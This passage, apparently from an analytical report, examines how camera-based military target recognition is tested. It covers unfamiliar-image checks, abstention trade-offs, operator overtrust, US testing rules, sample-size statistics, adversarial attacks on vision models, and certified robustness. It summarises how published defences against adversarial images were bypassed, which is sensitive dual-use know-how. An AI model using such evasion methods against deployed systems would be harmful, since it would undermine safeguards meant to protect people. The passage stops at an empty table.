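After the noise was removed, the check flagged most images as unfamiliar, though both copies still classified nearly all of them correctly. The change from simulated to real images was a more serious problem but set off far fewer flags. On real images from a similar angle, the weakest copy gave 417 wrong answers. The check flagged 194 of them and missed 223, and it also flagged 212 right answers. All four copies that the researchers examined closely were less accurate on flagged images than on the others, so the flags were somewhat informative, but not enough to replace a measure of accuracy. The steep-angle set had only 114 images, covering two vehicle types.

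An image can be unfamiliar for two reasons, which need opposite responses. The system should refuse to name a vehicle type that isn't on its list, but it should still recognise a listed type, such as a T-72, under a new camouflage net. A check based on the image's distance from the training data treats both cases the same way.

The distance can also miss a change that matters. The list of numbers contains only what the network has learned to extract, so if a network ignores gun barrels, an unfamiliar barrel hardly affects the distance. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using such internal features to detect changed conditions, but their own measurements are a reason for caution. Distortion moved the features less in the models pretrained on overhead images than in the other models, yet accuracy fell about as far.

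### The cost of declining to answer

A system can use its confidence or a separate flag to decide when to abstain and leave an image for a person or another look. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by dropping the least confident 10 percent of answers. On clear images, the remaining answers were more accurate. Under heavy distortion, the gain disappeared, and for a few models accuracy fell slightly.

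Low accuracy alone explains some of that shrinkage. If only 15 percent of answers are right, dropping a tenth of all answers raises accuracy to just 16.7 percent, even if every dropped answer was wrong. But the scores also became worse at identifying mistakes. The researchers measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones at every possible cut-off, and the excess error compared with a perfect ranking rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud.

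Even a check that recognises every unfamiliar target will flag some that the model has named correctly. Suppose a drone unit films 100 vehicles, 60 of them camouflaged, and its model correctly names 95 percent of the plain vehicles and 60 percent of the camouflaged ones. If the check flags all 60 camouflaged vehicles, 36 of those flags will be on vehicles the model named correctly.

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
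|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every time | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| Abstain on all camouflaged vehicles | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Abstaining on these 60 images prevents 24 mistakes but gives up 36 correct answers. An analyst, if one is available, could review them in 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. A drone that has lost its link can't consult an analyst, so if it abstains, it lets the vehicle go. An enemy who learned of the policy could protect any truck by painting it, even if the model would still have recognised it.

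Abstaining on all camouflaged vehicles may be the right policy for a weapon operating near civilians, but it is a poor one for software that only suggests where an analyst should look. A more selective system would abstain only on the camouflaged vehicles it is likely to get wrong. To do that, it would need reliable confidence scores, which tend to be unavailable on unfamiliar images.

### Asking a person to confirm

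Many armed forces rely on a person to catch the remaining errors. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike, according to an article carried by Air Force Times. This works best when people and models make different mistakes. An operator with a clear view of a striped truck can identify it immediately, whatever the model's score. But if the vehicle is a blur a few pixels wide, the operator has little more information than the software does.

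The value of the check also depends on how readily the operator disagrees with the model. Suppose the model reports 100 targets and only 25 are real, as in the Air Force test, and the operator approves 95 percent of the real ones, or about 24. If he rejects 80 percent of the false ones, he also approves 15 false targets. If he trusts the model more and rejects only half, he approves about 38 false targets.

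Experiments suggest such trust can be strong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people rapid series of eight pictures, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to say which it had been. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

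The participants did not follow the robot blindly. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. They were also more likely to keep answers they had felt sure of. The task tested memory under deliberately created uncertainty, and the researchers say it was not meant to model military image analysis. A talking robot may also be more persuasive than a box on a screen.

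Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a task closer to a military one. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds and a partly hidden view. After answering, they received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education.

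The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 percent, while its summary table gives 14 and 23 percent, but the ratio is similar. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 percent of trials. The total number of trials appears to include those in which the advice was right, so they probably followed more than 9 percent of the wrong advice.

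Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. Skill at the task is another explanation. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

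Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Relying more on a tested adviser makes sense if the description is accurate, but the researchers had made the "tested" adviser no more accurate than the other. A similar problem arises when an army moves a well-tested detector to a new landscape, where the earlier test results may no longer apply. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study of the same task, found that confidence in the particular algorithm mattered less to people who generally distrusted AI.

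Distrusting a system can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Over time, operators may also start making a model's errors themselves. In three experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people followed noticeably wrong advice from an AI. In at least one experiment, they kept making the same kind of mistake after they stopped receiving the advice. An analyst who works with a flawed detector for months could become worse at catching its errors.

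A fast pace of strikes also leaves less time to check each target again. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Because many people work in parallel, the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

A common suggestion is to have operators record their own answer before they see the machine's. Participants in both Holbrook's and Kahn's experiments did this, and many still deferred to the machine. A stronger arrangement would be to show a second person the image without the machine's label and hold the strike if the two people disagree. This would take more people and time, and neither experiment tested it.

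## How robustness is tested

Evaluators try to find out in advance where a system fails, because neither a model's confidence score nor a hurried operator can be relied on to catch mistakes on unfamiliar images. A robustness test measures how the system's performance changes under different conditions. Evaluators repeat such tests to map the operating envelope, the conditions in which they have shown that the system performs acceptably.

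The cheapest tests reuse images the developers already have, while the most realistic ones need drones, vehicles and soldiers. The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of whether troops can use a system effectively in realistic conditions. The manual focuses on models trained on labelled examples, which include most target detectors, and excludes generative AI.

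### Images held back from training

The simplest test is to run the finished model on images that engineers held back from training and measure its precision, recall or mAP. The manual distinguishes four datasets, only one of which stays hidden from the developers.

| Set | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check progress and adjust settings | Yes |
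| Test | Measure the trained model's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in operation | No |

The first three sets can all come from the same collection, so a good score on the ordinary test set is evidence only that the model works on more images of the same kind. The independent set must share no items with the others, represent the conditions of use and include out-of-distribution samples. Its images can be real, synthetic or both.

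Developers can inflate a test score without training on the test images if they use those images to choose among versions of a model. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent. It tests them on the same 200 images and delivers the one with the highest score. Chance typically moves each score by about 3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 85 percent on average, though it is no better than the rest. In practice, versions of one model share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller. Testing the chosen version on images the company has never seen would remove it.

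Near-duplicates also inflate scores. Suppose engineers cut videos into frames and randomly put 20 percent of the frames in the test set. The frames just before and after a test frame will both be in the test set only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). For the other 96 percent of test frames, the model has trained on an almost identical picture. The manual's ban on common items doesn't clearly prevent this, because successive frames are different images. Engineers can avoid this by keeping all the footage from one site or day in the same set. MSTAR's standard test has a similar weakness, since its training and test images differ by only two degrees in viewing angle.

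### Images altered in steps

Evaluators can learn what causes a failure by changing one thing about an image and leaving the rest alone. They add haze, blur or cover to labelled pictures in measured steps and record the model's score at each step, as the TNO researchers did with their grey snow and bars. The curve of scores shows roughly how much of the change a model can tolerate, but it directly measures only tolerance of artificial haze or cover. Kassaw and colleagues' results suggest that such tests are better at ranking models than at predicting accuracy on real pictures.

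The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a free software library that helps engineers build these tests. The American company Kitware developed it for a Pentagon programme that supplies tools for testing AI. A tester starts from an operational risk, such as a vibrating camera, and picks the function that imitates its effect on an image. The software makes altered copies of the test images over a range of settings, and the tester runs the detector on each copy and compares the scores. Some functions darken an image or add noise. Others calculate how a particular camera would have recorded the scene, given its lens, pixels, height and movement.

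The blur from vibration depends on the angle that one pixel covers, which is the pixel's width divided by the lens's focal length. With pixels 4 micrometres wide and a 20-millimetre lens, that angle is 0.0002 radians. If the drone turns the camera by 0.0004 radians during an exposure, each point in the scene smears across about two pixels.

Suppose a detector finds 91 percent of vehicles in sharp images, 88 percent with a one-pixel smear, 79 percent with two pixels and 52 percent with four. If the army requires 80 percent, the system falls below that requirement somewhere between one and two pixels of smear, which corresponds to 0.0002 to 0.0004 radians of movement. Engineers can then fit a steadier mount or train the model on blurred images.

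The same camera covers 2.4 centimetres of ground per pixel from 120 metres and 10 centimetres from 500 metres. A tank seven metres long appears about 290 pixels long from the lower height and 70 from the higher. Software can imitate this loss of detail by degrading a sharp picture, but it can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

This approach suits blur and distance because testers can use optics to predict how they change an image. Testers have no comparable formula for new camouflage, so they need real photographs or generated ones. Some of the generated multi-spectral covers in Stein and colleagues' study were misleading.

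### New images from other conditions

Images collected later, in another place or season, can contain changes that nobody thought to simulate. A good score on such images is evidence that the model works in similar conditions. Liezenga and colleagues ran a strong test of this kind with unpublished European footage, but place, viewpoint and weather all changed together. Filming the same vehicles with the same camera while varying one condition at a time would separate their effects.

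Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive. Four landscapes, three seasons, three heights, three kinds of cover and two times of day make 216 combinations. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, a systematic way to look for problems caused by interacting settings. In its common pairwise form, 12 well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings here, such as netting with winter or forest with dusk. They could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

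Evaluators also have to decide how to report the results. Suppose a detector produces these figures on a test of 1,000 vehicles.

| Condition | Vehicles | Found | Recall | False alarms per hour of footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 800 | 760 | 95% | 2 |
| Netting | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| Snow | 100 | 90 | 90% | 20 |

Overall recall is 90 percent even though the detector misses half of the netted vehicles. If the enemy puts nets on 800 of the vehicles and leaves 100 in each of the other conditions, overall recall drops to 58.5 percent with the same model. With a separate score for each condition, a commander can recalculate the average for the conditions he expects.

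Snow barely lowers recall but produces ten times as many false alarms, so recall alone would make it look nearly harmless. To measure false alarms properly, evaluators need plenty of footage with no targets. If every picture in a test set contains a tank, they learn little about how often the detector will report one in an empty field.

### Deliberate attacks

An enemy will look for a model's weak points, which tests under ordinary conditions can miss. The Department of Defense's manual requires tests of a system's survivability and lethality to include attacks on the AI itself. Testers may corrupt its training data (poisoning), query it to learn how it works (interrogation) or try to deceive it (evasion), for instance with an adversarial pattern.

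A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and often points to a remedy. If the attack fails, the test shows only that one team didn't succeed with the time and inside knowledge it had. In RAND's experiment, attackers who knew more about the classifier did more damage, so a test report should describe what the attackers knew as well as what they achieved.

### Simulation and field trials

Still images can't fully test a guidance unit, because its steering changes what the camera records next. An early mistake may turn the drone away from the target, or the drone may correct the mistake as it gets closer. A simulator can reproduce this feedback loop and repeat a rare or dangerous situation thousands of times. Evaluators can then count how many flights end at the right vehicle.

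Good simulation results are only as convincing as the simulator, so the manual requires evaluators to validate simulations, especially how faithfully they represent the system and its surroundings. Evaluators can, for example, run some of the same scenarios on a test range and compare the outcomes. These can differ widely, as they did for the weakest network in Rainey and colleagues' radar study.

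A field trial tests the real camera and computer against real vehicles. It can expose faults outside the model, such as a dirty lens, a slow processor or a confusing display. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small onboard computer. Compression can change the network's output, and under the manual, evaluators should consider this effect. A good result is evidence that the complete system worked with those crews, on that terrain and in that weather. Because each trial is expensive, evaluators can use cheaper tests to choose which conditions to prioritize for flights.

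The operator is part of the system under test. The manual requires evaluators to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. To measure this, a trial has to include cases in which the software is wrong, because otherwise an operator who approves every target it marks would get a perfect score.

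### A human baseline

A detector that finds 60 percent of vehicles may be poor or excellent, depending on how many a person would find in the same images. Maven's team lacked this human baseline, according to Manson. Evaluators can measure it by giving analysts the same images, the same list of classes and a realistic time limit.

The most useful test compares people alone, software alone and people using the software. Suppose analysts alone find 80 of 100 vehicles, the software finds 70, and analysts using the software find 76. Without the result for analysts alone, evaluators would conclude that the combination helped, even though the analysts did worse with the software than without it. An army might still want the software if it cut the work from an hour to ten minutes, so evaluators should record time as well as errors. The manual requires them to evaluate how people and software work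 together, but its procedures don't explicitly call for a comparison with people working alone.

### Retesting after an update

Testing is particularly useful for comparing two models, because both are run on the same images and many flaws in the test set affect them equally. Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 vehicles. After retraining, it finds 60 of the vehicles it had missed but loses 40 it had found. Recall rises from 80 to 82 percent, and a buyer who looked only at overall recall would install the update. But if 35 of the 40 new misses are vehicles filmed from the ground, the army should use the new version on its drones and keep the old one on its trucks. Liezenga and colleagues found a loss of this kind after extra training on drone images.

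Even an imperfect test set can reveal failures of this kind before soldiers encounter them. The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for when a system in service needs more testing. Evaluators must help detect changes in the incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version if problems appear. The independent test set is supposed to grow over time, so a camouflage pattern that caused one version to fail can be used to test the next. Planners must also allow for D'Amour and colleagues' finding that training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

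### Whether the American rules still apply

The manual's operational tests come fairly late. Engineers run developmental tests earlier to find faults while the design is still easy to change. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because a small change in the input can change the output, and because behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. Frequent updates make it even harder to generalise from one test.

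The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how software will behave. They might prove that a guidance program never steers outside a permitted area. They help less with recognition, because nobody has defined mathematically what a tank looks like.

Weapons also come under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which is meant to reduce failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to an official release published by DoD ManTech. *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a summary hosted by the technology supplier Carahsoft, includes a requirement that a weapon has performed appropriately "under realistic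 conditions". For a camera-guided drone, those conditions should include camouflage and bad weather, but the phrase doesn't specify how much of either.

The manual and the guidebook both appear to be current. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of rules from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), still included the manual in July 2026 and recorded no changes to it. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists the guidebook and shows no replacement in its entries up to April 2026.

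The directive is less settled. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would offset those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

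The wording matters too, because the extra review depends on which weapons count as autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update and that there is no agreement on what the term means.

### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing and issued the manual. Its staff was to fall from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The armed services kept their own test teams, so the cut did not end operational testing.

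The cut looks larger when measured against authorised posts, because many were vacant. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a 76 percent reduction, and had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

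DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for delivering weapons. Remaining staff told the GAO that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their expertise. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it reported no confirmed cases.

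In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's acting director wrote that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office took its annual reports off public view during 2026, so outsiders now have less chance to check that claim. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real, but the reports also gave voters and researchers a rare independent account of whether weapons worked.

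The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose work includes evaluation and monitoring, is also short of staff. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report behind those figures, examined selected military AI projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials on three of ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. Without monitoring, a drop in accuracy when the front line moves could go unnoticed until crews complain.

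Responsibility for testing autonomous weapons may also be shifting. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is preparing a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems as the organisation to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A task force that both tests and deploys a drone should hear quickly from the troops who use it, but it will be less independent than DOT&E when a test goes badly.

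## What test results cannot show

Even an independent, fully staffed test office can test a weapon only a limited number of times, in conditions its staff thought of. To judge how the weapon will perform on other flights, evaluators have to make assumptions about chance, untested conditions and how the enemy will behave.

### No errors in 300 trials

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that sometimes errs can have a lucky run. The chance of a flawless run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

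(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and warn doctors not to conclude that a treatment is harmless from a small trial in which nobody had a bad reaction.

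Showing that an error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper bound to 1.6 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent again takes about 470 trials in total.

False alarms can require the larger test sample. When only 2 percent of the objects on a patrol are targets, a classifier needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent for 95 percent of its alarms to be correct. To show that it meets this standard, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 harmless objects without one false alarm. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 100 of the 3,000 objects stood in snow, the upper bound on the false alarm rate in snow is 3 percent.

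Most detectors do make errors in a test, and then the usual 95 percent margin for an accuracy of a on n images is

±1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n].

Stein and colleagues had 69 photographs of vehicles under multi-spectral covers and reported mAP. The margin-of-error formula for accuracy doesn't strictly apply to mAP, but it gives a rough idea of the uncertainty with so few images. For 75 percent accuracy on 69 images, the margin is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 85 percent. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 1,800 images.

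### 300 frames of one tank

If a drone's camera records 300 frames in ten seconds and the detector finds a tank in all of them, the result is closer to one successful trial than to 300. The frames show the same tank in the same light against the same field, so a detector that succeeds in the first frame will probably succeed in the rest. At 95 percent confidence, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 1 percent after 300 independent successes, but after a single success the bound is 95 percent.

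*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of PE-Core L, one of the CLIP-type models from TNO's occlusion study, on 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81 percent of the images correctly in one video, 45 percent in another and 88 percent in the third. The three figures average 71 percent. If the 289 images were independent, the margin of error around that average would be about 5 points. If each video counts as one trial, the standard formula for small samples gives a margin of 57 points, so the three results are almost no help in predicting how the model would do on a fourth video.

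Many pictures of one vehicle can mislead evaluators in the same way, because they sample only that vehicle. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a network trained on MSTAR radar images that included only one version of the T-72. It recognised 93 percent of the test images of that version but only 72 percent of those of other T-72s. These are averages over 100 training runs, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the gap. A-ConvNet lost only about two points on other versions of the vehicles in Li and colleagues' test, so the size of the drop depends on the network and the set-up.

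### 192,000 combinations

Suppose evaluators want to cover 10 types of vehicle, 8 viewing angles, 4 ranges, 5 levels of cover, 6 kinds of camouflage, 5 kinds of weather and 4 terrains. Each list is short, but together they make

10 × 8 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 192,000 combinations.

Testing 192,000 combinations of conditions with one ten-minute flight each would take 32,000 hours, or more than three and a half years of flying around the clock. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in every combination would take 300 trials of each without an error, or 57.6 million trials in total. Testing each combination at three times of day would triple these totals.

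Some of the combinations never occur, and a simulator can easily produce the others. A detector that processes 30 images a second could work through one simulated image of each in under two hours. But one image of each isn't enough to establish an error rate, and every result would depend on how accurately the simulator renders nets, mud and snow.

Combinatorial testing greatly reduces the number of trials. Covering every pair of settings takes at least 80 trials, because each of the 10 types has to appear at each of the 8 angles, and covering every set of three takes at least 480. The method works well for ordinary software, where a fault often appears every time its two or three causes occur together. But a neural network may fail on one picture of a netted tank at dusk and succeed on the next, so one success doesn't show that the network is reliable for that pair of settings.

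Software can also help people find patterns in the errors a test produces. Alblas and colleagues used a vision-language model to group test images with similar surroundings and a second model to describe each group in five words. If most of a detector's errors fall into a group described as "snow, road, trees", engineers know where to look next. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers don't think the method is ready to run without people. The method also can't reveal a failure in a condition that nobody photographed.

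### Between the tested points

Engineers test an aircraft at several speeds and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Physics supports this assumption and predicts where it will fail, such as near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, for most machine-learning systems no theory predicts where behaviour will change suddenly. Failures may be scattered throughout the conditions of interest instead of at the edges.

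The guidebook concludes that standard statistical test plans tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are, because the plans rely on interpolation, or estimating results between the tested points. It adds that even covering arrays, the lists of trials used in combinatorial testing, may not be enough. The eight viewing angles in the example are 45 degrees apart, but Alcorn and colleagues found that turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to make a classifier fail. A detector could therefore pass at all eight angles and still fail somewhere between two of them.

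Interpolation can still be useful, because a detector's average recall over hundreds of vehicles often falls fairly smoothly as blur or distance increases, even when its results on individual pictures vary erratically. If it finds 90 percent of tanks at 200 metres and 86 percent at 400, something close to 88 percent is a sensible guess for 300, but that guess gives little information about the worst case.

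The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To look for the worst cases, testers use each result to choose the next trial, moving towards conditions where the system does badly. They can find many failures this way, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places.

Designers can also limit the damage from failures that testers didn't find. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the network during operation and switches to a simpler, more dependable system when the network seems untrustworthy. On a drone, the simpler system might break off the attack. Testers have to show that the monitor detects the dangerous cases, which is hard for vision. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the checks for unfamiliar images missed more than half of the weakest network's errors on real radar images from a similar angle.

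### An opponent who reacts

The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble the test. They may differ because the weather changes, or because an enemy deliberately changes something to defeat the detector. Repainting is one of the cheapest ways to do that.

A test can measure a detector's recall in each condition, but the enemy partly controls how many vehicles are in each. In the earlier example of a 1,000-vehicle test, putting nets on most of the vehicles cut overall recall from 90 to 58.5 percent. If crews learn which condition is hardest for the detector, they can move more vehicles into it. They may also invent a condition that the test didn't include.

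Paint that a detector handles badly can become more common among enemy trucks even if the enemy doesn't understand the detector or notice that the paint helps. Suppose 5 of 100 trucks have such paint. Each week, drones destroy 10 percent of the trucks with this paint and 20 percent of the others. After ten weeks without replacements, about 15 percent of the surviving trucks have the paint. If crews copy the paint of trucks that keep coming back, it spreads much faster.

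An enemy has limited choices. Crews can't make it snow, they may not know which condition the detector finds hardest, and driving only at night or under trees slows them down. The lowest recall among the conditions an enemy could create is therefore more useful for planning than the overall average, though it still leaves out tricks nobody has tried.

### Defences that passed their first tests

Research on adversarial patterns shows that a test can badly overstate protection against an opponent who adapts. Researchers have repeatedly proposed a defence, shown that existing attacks failed against it, and then seen somebody defeat it with an attack designed for it.

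*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers broke many early defences against altered images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting such images and showed that an attacker who knew about the methods could evade all ten. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven left the underlying weakness in place and only made it hard for an attacker to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change the image. The researchers found ways around all seven, at least in part. In a later review, researchers tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them.

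Hiding a model's gradient may stop attacks that follow it, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker with another method can find them. If a defence's developers test it only with attacks that follow the gradient, a failed attack looks like proof of strength.

Standard test suites have reduced the problem but not ended it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how Croce and Hein assembled a fixed set of strong attacks in 2020 and tested more than 50 defended models with it. All but one were less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues retested diffusion purification, a newer defence that tries to remove an attack by adding noise to the image and cleaning it with a generative model. Earlier tests had calculated the gradient incorrectly and tried too few of the defence's random variations. With both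 mistakes corrected, the protection collapsed.

Two papers from 2026 continue the pattern. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* deals with defences that give a classifier extra "dummy" classes to absorb attacks. A standard attack pushes the image into a dummy class and counts this as a success, although the defender can still recover the right answer. Standard test suites therefore overestimated how well these defences withstand an attack that takes the dummy classes into account. *Dashed Line Defense* reports that adaptive attacks also get past defences that disguise a model's output scores to mislead anyone querying it, and proposes a replacement.

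Defences against printed patches have a mixed record. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks for particular defences, they easily bypassed SAC, but PAD held up. They also found DIFFender harder to attack than NutNet, and attribute this to the randomness of its diffusion model. This explanation is somewhat doubtful, because randomness was one reason earlier tests overrated diffusion purification. DIFFender may be the sounder defence, but an attack's difficulty with randomness isn't strong evidence that it is.

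Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, has held up better than most defences, but it usually protects only against the kinds of attack used in training. Talluri cites a comparison of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing.

The published attacks probably exaggerate the danger to a fielded weapon. Most of them altered image pixels directly, often with full access to the model, and researchers have more reason to publish a successful attack on a defence than a failed one. Still, an army that buys a detector with such a defence should ask whether an independent team designed attacks specifically for it.

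### What a mathematical certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a defined limit can alter a model's answer. No later attack within that limit can succeed unless the proof or the software contains a mistake. However, camouflage and painted patterns usually fall far outside the limits for which mathematicians can produce such proofs.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this answer stays the same for any change to the original image smaller than

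R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

To compare a change with this radius, one squares the change in every colour value of every pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root. A 100-by-100-pixel colour patch contains 30,000 values. Changing each by half the brightness range gives √(30,000 × 0.5²), or about 87, which is 135 times the certified radius. Changing just one pixel by half the range in all three colours gives 0.87, so the certificate doesn't cover that either.

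More computing doesn't close the gap. Even if the model classified all 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the rule of three would give a lower bound of about 0.99997 for p_A, and the radius would still be only about 2. Stronger noise increases the radius but makes the vehicle harder to recognise. The 2019 paper proves that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

Certificates that limit how far any single colour value may change weaken even more as images get larger. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that this guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of colour values. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000, so a radius of 0.64 becomes a limit of 0.0017 per value, less than half of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

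Certificates for patches deal better with printed patterns because they allow any change of colour within a limited area. *CertMask* (2025) describes a set of masks arranged so that at least some of them completely cover any patch up to a known size, anywhere in the image. The patch can't affect the masked copies of the image in which it is covered. The software classifies the masked copies and certifies an answer when a patch of that size couldn't have overturned it.

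This would cover the 100-pixel patch that defeats smoothing, if the masks are large enough and the classifier can still recognise what remains. But CertMask leaves patches of unknown size, and video, to future work. Both matter for a drone, because a patch grows in the image as the drone approaches. With the camera from the vibration example, a square one metre wide spans about 42 pixels at 120 metres, 100 at 50 metres and 167 at 30 metres. A certificate for patches up to 100 pixels wide would therefore stop applying to this square once the drone came within about 50 metres. If the pattern covers the whole vehicle, masking it also hides the vehicle from the classifier.

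A certificate also proves only that the model's answer won't change within a set limit, not that the answer is correct. If the model calls a tractor a tank, it is guaranteed to keep doing so within that limit. Nobody has mathematically described all possible camouflage nets, mud or winter conditions, so a certificate can't cover those changes.

### When familiar tests do predict unfamiliar results

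The best argument against this pessimism is that models that do well on familiar images also tend to do well on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on images like those used in training with their accuracy on images that differed in various ways. On suitably stretched scales, the results often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar images that accuracy on familiar images accounts for.

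| Training images | Changed test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
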